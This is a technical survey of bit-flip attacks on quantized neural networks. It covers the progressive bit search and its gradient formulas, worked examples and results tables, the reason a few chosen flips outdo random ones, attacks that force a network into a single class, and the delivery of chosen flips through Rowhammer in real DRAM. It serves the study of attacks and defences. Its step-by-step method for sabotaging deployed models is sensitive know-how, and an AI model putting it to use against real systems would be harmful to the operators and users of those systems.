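The fall from 47% to 3% in AlexNet therefore came with a loss of 17 percentage points of accuracy, while the adjusted cap gave most of the benefit without reducing accuracy. Neither cap protects the last layer, which has no ReLU to replace. Li and colleagues had similar success with accidental errors by recording the normal range of values in each layer, adding a 10% margin, and treating anything outside it as a fault. This caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer. Ranger, a later tool that forces such values back into range, made eight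 networks between 3 and 50 times more resilient without reducing their accuracy.

The other remedy is to store the weights in a format that has no exponent. Hong and colleagues tested every bit of two low-precision versions of LeNet-5. In the floating-point version, 49% of the weights were vulnerable. With 8-bit integers, none were, a larger improvement than they had expected. In a version that stores most weights as −1 or 1, 1% were vulnerable, mostly in the first and last layers. (The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 50% to 1–2%.) They tested only one small digit-reading network and flipped one bit at a time, so the result doesn't rule out serious damage from several flips together.

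## 2019: a search for the most harmful bits in quantized networks

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* that quantization does not protect a network against an attacker who can flip several well-chosen bits. Hong and colleagues had found no single harmful flip in an 8-bit digit reader, which had made quantization look like good protection against memory faults.

Quantized networks were harder to attack because flipping a bit can't make an integer weight enormous, as it can a floating-point one. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with 11.7 million weights, accuracy fell by only 0.6%. Because random flips did so little damage, they wrote a search that uses gradients to propose a few bits and then tests those.

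### The optimisation problem

Write B for the stored weight bits, B̂ for a damaged copy, x for a small sample of images, f(x; B) for the network's output on that sample, and t for the answers that count as right. The attacker wants to

maximise L(f(x; B̂), t) − L(f(x; B), t), with at most N_b bits different between B̂ and B.

L is the loss and N_b is the maximum number of bit flips. The undamaged network's loss is constant, so the attacker maximizes the damaged network's loss within that limit. Rakin and colleagues use the undamaged network's outputs as t, so the attacker needs sample images but no correct labels.

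### The gradient of a single bit

The search starts from the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight. A weight is its stored integer times the step size Δ, so the chain rule gives a slope for every bit too. For an 8-bit weight w,

∂L/∂bᵢ = 2ⁱ · Δ · ∂L/∂w for the bits b₀ to b₆, and

∂L/∂b₇ = −128 · Δ · ∂L/∂w for the sign bit.

The minus sign is there because the sign bit subtracts 128 when it is 1. Within any weight, the sign bit has the steepest slope, twice as steep as the next bit's and 128 times as steep as the lowest bit's.

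A steep slope is useful to the attacker only if the bit can move in the right direction. A stored 0 can only go up to 1, and a stored 1 can only go down to 0, so half of the cases are no use:

| Stored bit | Slope of the loss for that bit | Does a flip raise the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | yes |
| 0 | negative | no |
| 1 | positive | no |
| 1 | negative | yes |

A weight stored as 21 has a sign bit of 0. Flipping that bit lowers the stored value to −107, which helps the attacker only if the loss rises as the weight falls. In that case ∂L/∂w is negative and ∂L/∂b₇ is positive, so, by the table, the attacker flips the bit.

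Flipping a bit changes it by exactly 1, so the size of the loss's slope with respect to that bit estimates how much the flip will change the loss. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which is doubtful when a weight jumps by 128 steps, so the search doesn't rely on the slopes alone.

### Progressive bit search

Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. The program computes the loss on the sample images and the slope for every weight bit.
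2. In each layer, it picks the bit with the steepest slope among those whose flip should raise the loss.
3. It flips that layer's candidate, measures the loss, and restores the bit, then does the same for the next layer.
4. It flips the candidate that gave the highest loss and leaves it flipped.

The next round recomputes the slopes on the damaged network. The search stops when accuracy is low enough or the rounds run out. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* explains that if no single flip raises the loss in a round, the search tries combinations of two or more.

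ResNet-18 has about twenty layers with weights, so each round of the search needs one gradient calculation and about twenty loss calculations. Testing every bit would need 93.5 million loss calculations.

### One round on a small network

Suppose a network classifies a two-pixel image with values 2 and 1 as either A or B, using one hidden ReLU neuron. Its four weights are stored as 4-bit integers with a step size of 0.1. The first layer's weights are stored as 3 and 2, so the hidden neuron's value is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The second layer's weights are stored as 6 for class A and 1 for class B, which makes the scores 0.48 and 0.08. The network correctly picks A, with a loss of ln(1 + e^(0.08 − 0.48)) = 0.513.

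The table shows the sign bit of each weight. No other bit has a slope steeper than 0.16 in either direction.

| Weight | Stored integer | After a sign flip | Slope of the sign bit | Should the flip raise the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first input | 3 (0011) | −5 | +0.32 | yes |
| Layer 1, second input | 2 (0010) | −6 | +0.16 | yes |
| Layer 2, class A | 6 (0110) | −2 | +0.26 | yes |
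| Layer 2, class B | 1 (0001) | −7 | −0.26 | no |

Flipping the sign of the class B weight would lower B's score and increase the network's confidence in A, so the search rules it out. That leaves one candidate flip per layer, from 3 to −5 in layer 1 and from 6 to −2 in layer 2. Based on the slopes, the layer 1 flip should do more damage.

The test gives the opposite order. With −5 in layer 1, the neuron's sum is −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.693. With −2 in layer 2, the scores are −0.16 and 0.08, and the network predicts B. The loss is higher, at 0.820, so the search keeps the layer 2 flip.

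That flip also changes the slopes for the next round. The hidden neuron now supports class B, so silencing it would lower the loss from 0.820 to 0.693. The flip from 3 to −5 is therefore no longer a candidate.

The code released for the attack, *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense* by elliothe, includes a log of the same process on a real 8-bit ResNet-18. The first flip changed a weight in the first layer from 21 to −107. The loss on 128 sample images rose from 0.61 to 0.82, and test accuracy fell from 69.5% to 67.5%. The second flip changed a stored weight in another layer from −1, which is almost zero, to 127, the largest value the format allows, and accuracy fell to 59.8%. Finding each bit took less than two seconds.

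### Results

Rakin and colleagues ran the search five times on each network, each time with a new random sample of test images (128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet). They simulated all the flips. The accuracy of the 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet fell from about 69.5% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, after a median of 13 flips among 93,516,096 bits. The percentages printed in the paper don't agree with its counts, so the last column here comes from dividing the counts.

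| Network (8-bit, ImageNet) | Weight bits | Median flips | Share of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 17 | 1 in 29 million |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5 million | 13 | 1 in 7.2 million |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 11 | 1 in 16 million |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 11 | 1 in 19 million |

ResNet-50 has more than twice as many weight bits as ResNet-18, but it took two fewer flips to break. MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, was far more vulnerable. In elliothe's log, flipping one bit changed a weight from −41 to 87 and cut the 8-bit version's accuracy from 71.1% to about 0.2%. The search found that bit using only ten sample images.

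On CIFAR-10, Rakin and colleagues attacked ResNets with 20 to 56 layers at three levels of precision and counted the bit flips needed to bring accuracy below 11%, just above the 10% expected from guessing. The table gives the median of five runs, with the range in brackets.

| Layers | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| 32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
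| 44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| 56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

Of the 60 runs, 48 needed fewer than 20 flips. Lower precision did not consistently make the networks easier or harder to break. The ranges matter as much as the medians, since the attack broke the same 4-bit network after 14 flips with one sample of images and after 50 with another. In one run, the greedy search flipped a bit and later flipped it back, so 23 flips left only 21 bits changed.

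Rakin and colleagues describe the damaged network as a random output generator. Stutz and colleagues, who later ran the same attack, found that it tends to make the network give the same answer for every picture, which also gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as random guessing would.

### Thirteen chosen flips against 100 random ones

The same ResNet-18 lost less than 1% of its accuracy to 100 random bit flips and nearly all of it to 13 chosen ones. These results are consistent because random flips are very unlikely to hit the chosen bits. The chance that 100 random flips include at least one of the 13 is about 100 × 13 / 93.5 million, or one in 72,000, and the chance that they include all 13 is about one in 10⁷⁸.

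Raising the error rate doesn't help much. At p = 1%, the chance that 13 given bits all flip is

0.01¹³ = 10⁻²⁶.

Someone who tried a billion random patterns every second would wait about three billion years, on average, to see that set.

The chance that random errors ruin the network could be higher than this, because other harmful sets exist, and nobody knows how many. A random pattern at p = 1% contains roughly 10⁶⁸ different sets of 13 flips, so if even a tiny share of all possible sets were as bad as the attacker's, such patterns would often contain one. Many small errors can also add up without any especially harmful set. The error of one 8-bit CIFAR-10 network that Stutz and colleagues trained rose from about 4% to an average of 32% at p = 1%, which is about 440,000 flips. The damage that random errors do at a given rate has to be measured by experiment.

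The sign bit alone can't explain the gap either. Attacks of this kind almost always flip sign bits, but about 12 or 13 of 100 random flips also hit sign bits, which is about as many flips as the attack needs in total. The difference must come largely from which weights the flips hit and how the flips combine.

### What the attack assumes

The attacker in these experiments has white-box access to the network but doesn't have its training data. The attack uses sample images, which *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) replaced with synthetic ones tuned to match statistics stored inside the network. Four bit flips then cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.96% to 13.94%. That is fewer than the 11 flips in the 2019 results, but it left accuracy well above chance.

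The flips were simulated, so every chosen bit changed as intended. Chosen bits are much harder to flip in real memory, and work on that problem followed from 2020.

The search also adds one flip at a time and does not look for pairs of bits that are harmless individually but cause severe damage when flipped together, so it could miss a smaller set of flips that does the same damage.

### How the count depends on the network

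Batch normalization, which ResNets use, rescales the values inside a network with averages recorded during training. Group normalization instead calculates the averages from each picture, so they can adjust when a flipped weight shifts the values.

Stutz and colleagues ran the official code of the 2019 attack on CIFAR-10 networks with 5.5 million 8-bit weights. They let it flip five bits per round and kept the worst of five runs. They trained some of the networks with weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a small fixed range.

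| Network | Test error after 160 flips | After 320 flips | After 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | 34.4% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Group normalization, clipped | 14.8% | 25.0% | 49.6% |
| Batch normalization, clipped | 89.5% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Before the attack, the error was about 5%. The network with group normalization and no clipping therefore needed between 160 and 320 flips to collapse, more than ten times as many as most of the networks in the 2019 paper. The two clipped networks show the effect of normalization most directly, since the one with batch normalization had already collapsed at 160 flips. That was the smallest number tested, so this network may have needed far fewer.

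The attack doesn't change the normalization layers' own parameters, so flips there can't explain the difference. Stutz and colleagues saw the same pattern with random errors. At a bit error rate of p = 0.5%, an unclipped network had an average test error of 11.3% with group normalization and 52.5% with batch normalization. They suspect that the averages batch normalization records during training no longer fit once the weights have changed. In support of this, the error fell considerably when they calculated the averages from the test images instead.

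Normalization explains only part of a network's vulnerability to bit flips. AlexNet predates batch normalization and doesn't use it, yet 17 flips were enough to ruin it. Group normalization also looked safer than it was, partly because the 2019 search was weak. Stutz and colleagues built a stronger attack that adjusts many weights together, with variants that include pushing every picture towards one class. With 160 flips, it raised the error of the unclipped group-normalization network to 91%, compared with 34% for the 2019 search.

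Flip counts vary just as widely outside image classification. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested quantized networks that control robots. Naive flips left the robot's actions essentially unchanged, while flips chosen by a gradient-ranked search reduced its task success rate to zero. The number of flips needed differed about a hundredfold between designs.

### Rerunning the search in 2026

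The basic result has held up. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, ran progressive bit search on six 8-bit networks and brought four of them to chance accuracy within 6 to 19 flips. On the other two, ResNet50 and MobileNetV1, the search stopped slightly too early because it ends when accuracy on its own small sample reaches chance. On other images, ResNet50 still scored 13.0%, where chance was 11.2%, and MobileNetV1 scored 50.3%, where chance was 50%.

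Random flips again did little damage. After up to 64 flips spread over all the stored parameters, median accuracy barely changed for five of the six networks. The exception was DS-CNN, a tiny network that recognises spoken commands, whose accuracy fell to chance in 33.4% of runs.

DS-CNN is an exception because 8-bit networks don't store everything in 8 bits. They usually keep their biases as 32-bit integers or floating-point numbers, because rounding a bias would shift every output it feeds into. A flip in a high bit of a 32-bit bias can change it much more than any flip can change an 8-bit weight. Abumandour and colleagues measured the squared change in the network's output scores after one random flip, and found it was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a typical group of biases as for a typical group of 8-bit weights. These wide numbers hold 9.7% of DS-CNN's parameter bits, so about six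 of 64 random flips land in them. In the network with the smallest share, 0.2%, most sets of 64 flips miss them.

The 100-flip test of 2019 covered only the quantized weights, so it could not have shown how much damage random flips do in the wide numbers. Abumandour and colleagues confined random flips to the wide numbers, without using gradients or the weights' values. On the four networks where progressive bit search had needed 6 to 19 flips, a typical successful run needed only 2 to 4. An 8-bit network therefore tolerates random flips partly because few of them land in the small part of memory where almost any flip does damage.

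## Why targeted flips do more damage than random ones

Thirteen chosen flips ruined a ResNet-18 that 100 random flips barely affected. All of those flips fell on 8-bit weights, so wide numbers can't be the reason. Much of the difference comes from how the effects of several flips add up. Random flips raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so their effects largely cancel, whereas an attacker chooses flips that all raise it and can pick the weights where the effect is largest.

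### How the effects add up

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss for weight i, and δᵢ the amount by which a flip changes that weight. If the loss behaves like a straight line over changes of this size, then k flips change it by

change in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_kδ_k.

Progressive bit search uses this first-order approximation to rank bits. The sign of each term depends on the sign of the gradient and on whether the stored bit is 0 or 1.

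For random flips, suppose the terms are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum of k terms has mean zero and standard deviation s√k. A hundred times as many random flips therefore typically change the loss only ten times as much.

When an attacker chooses the k flips, every term is positive, so the sum is k times their average size. The attacker also chooses the largest terms in the network, so that average is far above s.

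### Sixteen flips among a million weights

Suppose a network has a million 8-bit weights with the same step size, and their gradients are normally distributed around zero. Let one unit be the change in loss from flipping the top bit of a weight whose gradient is one standard deviation from zero.

Sixteen out of a million values in a normal distribution lie more than about 4.16 standard deviations above the average, and those sixteen average about 4.4. The best 16 flips therefore add up to about 16 × 4.4 = 70 units.

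A random flip usually misses the top bit. Flipping one of the other seven bits moves the weight by 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/128 as much. The mean square of all eight changes, counting the top bit's as 1, is almost exactly 1/6. The change from one random flip therefore has a standard deviation of √(1/6), or 0.41 units, and the total change from 16 flips has a standard deviation of 0.41 × √16 = 1.6 units.

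The table splits the difference into steps. A ± marks a standard deviation, because the change can go either way.

| Sixteen flips | Change in loss, in units |
|---|---|
| Random bits of random weights | ±1.6 |
| Top bits of random weights | ±4 |
| Top bits of random weights, using only flips that raise the loss | +13 |
| Top bits of the 16 weights where this raises the loss most | +70 |

Choosing the top bit multiplies the damage by about 2.4, choosing the right direction by about 3, and choosing the right weights by about 5.5. If a defender could protect the top bit of every weight, the attacker would need only about 33 flips of the next bit to reach 70 units, about twice as many as before.

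The change in loss from k random flips has a standard deviation of 0.41 × √k units. That reaches 70 units at about 29,000 flips, or 0.37% of the network's eight million bits. Even then, only about one random pattern in six raises the loss by at least 70 units, and another one in six lowers it by at least as much. Doubling the number of chosen flips to 32 almost quadruples the number of random flips needed to match them, to about 110,000.

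The size of the network makes little difference in this model. With a hundred million weights, the best 16 flips add up to about 85 units, because the largest values drawn from a normal distribution grow very slowly with the number of draws. This fits the finding that ResNet-50 needed no more flips than ResNet-18, although a unit may not be the same size in both networks.

For the ResNet-18 experiment, with 11.7 million weights, the model predicts about 64 units for 13 chosen flips and a standard deviation of about 4 for 100 random ones, a ratio of 16. The measured accuracy losses were about 69 percentage points for the chosen flips and 0.6 for the random ones, a ratio of more than 100. The comparison is rough because accuracy isn't proportional to loss, but it suggests that the model understates the gap.

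### Where the first-order model fails

The model implies that random flips improve the network about half the time, but experiments contradict this. Stutz and colleagues tested 50 random patterns of bit flips on an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network at p = 0.5%. The error rose from 4.3% to an average of 11.3%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points across the patterns. If the effects cancelled, many of the patterns would have left the error near 4.3%, which is almost five standard deviations below the average.

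The first-order model leaves out curvature, which also appeared in the pruning formula from *Optimal Brain Damage*. A flip that changes a weight by δ adds about ½hδ² to the loss, where h is the curvature for that weight. Since δ² is never negative and the curvature is mostly positive after training, these terms add up instead of cancelling. Their total under random flips therefore grows in proportion to k and eventually exceeds the first-order total, which grows as √k. In a flat minimum, the curvature terms are small.

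Suppose that curvature adds a tenth of a unit for each top-bit flip in the example. A random flip then adds a sixtieth of a unit on average, so about 4,200 random flips raise the average loss by 70 units. That is far fewer than 29,000, but still 260 times as many as the attacker needs. Curvature adds only 1.6 units to the damage from the 16 chosen flips. This correction is still too simple for real networks, where damage can grow faster than the number of flips. When Stutz and colleagues doubled the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, the rise in test error quadrupled from 7 points to 28.

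Flips also interact. In the earlier two-pixel network, the slopes of the two candidate flips give a predicted rise in loss of 0.58 if both are made. The actual rise is only 0.18, because the flip in layer 1 silences the neuron that the flip in layer 2 relies on. Progressive bit search therefore recomputes the gradients after every flip. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the choice of bits as a single optimisation problem over zeros and ones.

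The weakest assumption is probably that gradients are normally distributed. The *Ares* experiments showed that layers differ greatly in sensitivity. A mixture of many insensitive weights and a few very sensitive ones has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so extreme values are much more common.

The example changes a lot if 100 of the million weights have gradients that are typically 50 times larger, and the rest shrink slightly so that the overall standard deviation stays the same. The total from 16 random flips still has a standard deviation of 1.6 units, but the best 16 now add up to about 1,200. By the √k rule, matching that by chance would take more random flips than the network has bits. A test with 16 random flips would hit one of the 100 sensitive weights about once in 600 tries, so the network would almost always look sturdy. MobileNet-V2, which one flip ruined, and the large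 language models that a single flip can ruin look more like this case than like the normal one.

### The same gap in input noise

Researchers had already studied a similar gap between targeted and random changes to images. A tiny change chosen for its effect can make a network misclassify an image, while random noise has to be much stronger to do the same. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out the size of this difference in *Robustness of classifiers*.

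They treat an image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one per input value, and measure the straight-line distance r from that point to the nearest point where the network changes its answer. For a linear classifier, noise in a random direction has to travel about

√d × r

before the answer changes. The shortest route heads directly for the boundary, whereas a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length pointing that way. For the images given to one of the networks, √d was about 400.

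The theorem also covers intermediate cases, where the attacker can choose the worst change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one, so mostly random noise can still be dangerous when an attacker chooses a small part of it.

These results hold with high probability and up to constants, which are close to 1 when m is in the hundreds. For a single random direction, the bounds are loose because the direction may be almost parallel to the boundary. They run from about 0.3 to about 33 times √d × r when the theorem's failure parameter is 0.05, the value the paper uses as an illustration.

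The proof covers non-linear networks only if the boundary between any two nearby classes is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's curvature by the largest ball that fits against it from either side, with a smaller ball meaning a more curved boundary. They tested the √(d/m) rule on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces down to a hundredth of the full dimension. The measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. They didn't estimate the curvature numerically, which is hard in so many dimensions, but in two-dimensional slices the boundaries were nearly flat except where three classes meet.

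*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and quantization noise. Sparse noise is closer to bit flips because it changes only some of the inputs, but the results still concern noise in the inputs.

The cancellation argument also applies to weights, but the factor of √d doesn't, because it compares changes of equal length, while a bit-flip attacker can make only a limited number of changes. In the example with a million weights, the ideal change to all of them, with the same total length as 16 top-bit flips, would raise the loss by about 4,000 units. The effect of a random change of that length has a standard deviation of 4 units, so the ratio is 1,000, which is √d. The best 16 flips raise the loss by only 70 units. The ideal change can't be stored, because it would move a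 typical weight by about half of the smallest step that its stored integer can take.

Limiting the attacker to a random part of the network weakens the attack even less than the same limit does for images. If the attacker could flip only a random 1% of the bits, the best 16 flips would still add up to about 52 units instead of 70.

Two other differences are harder to quantify. The theorem is about the distance from one image to the decision boundary, but a flipped weight affects every image the network processes. Flipping a weight's top bit also changes it by about the size of the layer's largest weight, and the nearly flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues saw around images don't guarantee that the loss is nearly linear over such a large change.

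### Which bits attacks choose

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) reports statistics on which bits attacks flip, based on 7,500 simulated attacks on quantized image classifiers. The attacks used progressive bit search and two later methods. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, a class-targeted attack. The second, from *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), makes the classifier assign one chosen image to a chosen class.

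| Weights | Attacks | Changed weights | Share with the top bit flipped | Share expected from random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,700 | 158,310 | 80.4% | 12.5% |
| 4-bit | 3,800 | 147,106 | 71.4% | 25% |

The attacks clearly prefer the top bit, but less strongly than the model predicts. If the gradients were normally distributed, all of the best 16 flips in the example would be top bits. Flipping the next bit has half the effect, so its weight would need a gradient more than eight standard deviations from zero to compete.

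Heavy tails in the gradient distribution would make the strongest flips a mixture of top bits and lower bits. In a network with a few extremely sensitive weights, flipping the second bit of one of them can do more damage than flipping the top bit of any ordinary weight. The second bit is then the attacker's best option whenever flipping the top bit would move that weight in the wrong direction. If the number of weights with a gradient above t fell in proportion to 1/t^2.35, about 80% of the strongest flips would be top bits. This is only suggestive, because the data combine three attacks with different aims. An attack that tries not to affect other images may also prefer smaller changes.

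Velčický and colleagues used these statistics to design a storage format for 4-bit integers that requires 7 or 8 flips to make the change that a single top-bit flip used to make. Attacks needed about seven times as many flips on 4-bit networks and about twelve times as many on 8-bit ones. The format uses at least 50% more memory for the weights. Most of the increase in flips comes directly from the format, so the result confirms that attacks rely on the large changes that single top-bit flips make, but it provides little evidence about which weights they need.

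### First layers and last layers

In 2019, Rakin and colleagues proposed that errors grow as they pass through a network. They drew on an earlier argument about manipulated images, that networks behave almost linearly, so many small changes in the same direction add up to a large one. A wrong value in an early layer gets multiplied by the weights of every later layer, while a wrong value in the last layer affects only the scores.

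In a test on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 images, the search could flip bits in only one layer. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, about chance level, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. When the search could flip bits anywhere in the network, it needed 15 flips to reduce accuracy to 10%, nine of them in the first six layers.

The experiment shows that the first layer was easier to attack, but not that growing errors are the reason. VGG16's first layer has only 1,728 weights and applies each one at every position in the image, which is 1,024 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Changing one of these weights therefore disturbs the whole image even before later layers amplify the error. A weight in the last layer acts only once per image and on a single class. Rakin and colleagues also found that the search spread its flips more evenly in ResNets, which have connections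 that skip over layers, and they acknowledged that the linear theory may be too simple.

Later results show that last layers aren't safe either. Stutz and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with 320 bit flips, using one version of their attack designed only to raise the loss and another that targets a single class. They also confined the attack to a single layer. The table gives the highest test error they reached.

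| Network | No flips | All layers, raising the loss | All layers, class-targeted | Last layer only | First layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.89% | 8.54% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 89.06% |
| Weight clipping | 5.34% | 24.04% | 35.20% | 35.86% | 60.76% |

In the ordinary network, attacking only the last layer did as much damage as attacking all layers. The small effect of 20 last-layer flips on VGG16 may therefore be due more to the limits of the 2019 search than to the layer itself, although the network and the number of flips were different.

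The search for damaging flips across all layers of the clipped network missed the worst case. Flips in the first layer alone raised the error to 60.76%, while the same number of flips chosen from all layers raised it to only 35.20%. An attacker who can flip any bit can choose to flip only first-layer bits, so the true worst case for the whole network is at least 60.76%. Stutz and colleagues found that their search gets stuck easily and that aiming for one class makes the problem simpler. In the ordinary network, the same number of flips produced 91.18% error when the attack aimed for one class and 8.54% when it did not.

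### Collapse to one class

Aiming for a single class works well because the same set of flips has to cause errors on every picture. Raising one class's score for all pictures is much easier than changing the answer differently for each, since the weights can't vary from picture to picture.

The last layer shows how this can happen. A class's score is a sum of neuron values, each multiplied by one of that class's weights. In many networks, these values are ReLU outputs or averages of them, so they are never negative. If a flip raises one of the weights by δ, the score changes by δ times the neuron's value, so the flip never lowers the score on any picture. Several such flips to the same class's weights therefore never cancel each other out.

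Suppose the largest weight in the last layer is 0.5, and ten of the weights for "dog" are negative and multiply neurons whose values average 1. Flipping the sign bit of each of these ten weights from 1 to 0 raises the weight by about 0.5. Together, the ten flips raise the "dog" score by about 5 for a typical picture, so the network misclassifies many pictures as dogs. The 2017 attack had a similar effect by increasing a bias.

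Progressive bit search also often makes a network give the same answer to every input, even though it has no target class. The attack that Stutz and colleagues built seems to do the same on MNIST. An unprotected network's worst error was 91.08% at every limit they tested, from 80 flips to 320. A network that answers "5" to everything has exactly this error, because 892 of the 10,000 test images are 5s, the fewest of any digit.

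Targeted bit-flip attacks stop lowering accuracy near chance, because a network that gives every image the same label is still right for every image of that class. Rakin and colleagues noted in 2019 that their attack could not push accuracy to zero, whereas attacks on individual images can. The loss can keep rising after accuracy levels off, since the network can become more confident in the same wrong answer.

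The 2020 class-targeted attack is explicitly designed to cause this collapse. It minimises the loss computed as if the chosen class were correct for every picture, whereas progressive bit search raises the loss on the right answers. The search is otherwise much the same, with one flip per round. A second version applies the attack only to pictures from one class. A third does the same but adds the ordinary loss on all other pictures, so that the search avoids flips that reduce accuracy on them.

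Flipping 27 of the roughly 88 million weight bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 made it classify every picture of a hen as a goose. It still labelled 59.35% of the other pictures correctly, compared with about 69.5% for an undamaged 8-bit ResNet-18. The earlier attack had ruined the same type of network with 13 flips, so forcing a chosen error took about twice as many flips as causing general failure.

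## From 2020: which flips real memory can deliver

The searches described so far could pick any bit in a network. Rowhammer, however, can flip only the weak cells in a memory chip, and it usually flips each of them in only one direction. An attacker may therefore identify the most harmful bit but be unable to flip it.

### Matching a chosen bit to a weak cell

Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) built this restriction into the search in *DeepHammer* and then carried out the chosen flips in real memory. Their test machine used a 4 GB module of DDR3, an older type of DRAM, with about 600,000 weak cells. A given weight bit therefore has roughly a 1 in 57,000 chance of already being in a weak cell.

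An attacker who can influence where the weights are stored has much better odds. Operating systems manage memory in pages of 4 KB, or 32,768 bits. A page can go almost anywhere in memory, but each bit keeps its position within the page. If a module has 600,000 weak cells, about 18 of its physical pages have a weak cell at any given position. If half of those cells flip in the direction the attacker needs, about nine pages would suit any particular bit.

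To flip two bits in the same page, the attacker needs a place in memory with weak cells at both positions. Such places are rare, so the search by Yao and colleagues picks at most one bit per page. The 270,000 weights of an 8-bit ResNet-20 fill only about 66 pages, which limits the attacker to about 66 flips.

### Two to 24 flips in real DRAM

The search resembles progressive bit search with one extra check. It ranks candidate bits by how much damage flipping them would do, then goes down the list and skips any bit that no available weak cell can flip in the needed direction. Yao and colleagues tested it on 12 combinations of network and dataset, all with 8-bit weights. The table shows the smallest number of flips that brought each network to about chance accuracy.

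| Task | Network | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | LeNet | 3 |
| Spoken commands | VGG-11 | 5 |
| Spoken commands | VGG-13 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 21 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 2 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23 |
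| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 24 |

The three ImageNet ResNets needed 23 or 24 flips, about twice the medians of 11 to 13 from 2019. The restriction to weak cells probably explains little of this increase. On ResNet-20, the new search needed 21 flips with the restriction and 20 without it, whereas the 2019 paper reported a median of 10 for the same design. Most of the difference must come from the search or from how the researchers trained the networks. The restriction hardly mattered on this module, which had about nine suitable places for every bit.

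Random flips again did very little. A hundred of them lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by less than 1%, and a single random flip in quantized weights had no observable effect 99% of the time. Yao and colleagues also found that extra flips beyond the chosen ones reduced the damage, so they had to flip exactly the chosen bits. This fits the earlier point that the chosen flips work together and that random ones can cancel part of their effect.

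For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the search found several damaging sets, of 13, 18 and 20 flips. Yao and colleagues made each set of flips in real memory in under 100 seconds, and accuracy fell from 93% to just under 11% each time. Across all 12 combinations, making the flips took less than ten minutes, although mapping the weak cells beforehand took about five hours for each of the module's 16 banks (large blocks of rows). The attacker was a program without special privileges on the same machine, but it knew all the weights and could read the file that contained them.

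Because so many sets of bits work for the attack, protecting the most damaging ones didn't help much. Yao and colleagues ran an unrestricted search on VGG-16, marked the bits it found as protected, and repeated this for ten rounds. The attack was about as effective in the later rounds as in the first. Doubling the width of ResNet-20 helped somewhat, leaving accuracy at 14.2% after 30 flips, but it makes the network much larger.

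### When weak cells are rarer

Yao and colleagues then repeated the search on four CIFAR-10 networks, keeping only 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the weak cells they had found. The accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 still collapsed in every case. Neither VGG-16 nor ResNet-20 collapsed at 0.1%, and ResNet-20's accuracy fell only to 15.75% at 1%.

At 0.1%, only about one bit in a hundred has a suitable weak cell anywhere in the module. Yao and colleagues attribute ResNet-20's resistance to its small size, because its 66 pages leave few other bits to target when the best ones are unavailable. Size can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 has 138 million weights and also resisted the attack.

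Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements of 40 modules of DDR4, the generation of DRAM after DDR3, in which the number of bits that flipped ranged from 0.11 to 2,065 per million, with a median of 33. Yao and colleagues used a DDR3 module with about 17 per million, which was not unusually weak by that standard, though the tests used different methods. Their 0.1% sample corresponds to 0.017 per million, well below the rate for the least vulnerable of the 40 modules.

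### Attacking without knowing the weights

An attack that needs to flip particular bits fails when weak cells are rare, but one that can use any bit in a region of memory has far more chances. The 2026 attack on wide numbers, such as 32-bit biases, is of the second kind, and it typically needed 2 to 4 flips on four networks. In a ResNet-18, one random flip in the wide numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one in the 8-bit weights typically didn't lower it.

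CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, needs the network's structure but not its weights, gradients or any data. When every attempted flip succeeded, at least 89.8% of runs on each of six convolutional networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips.

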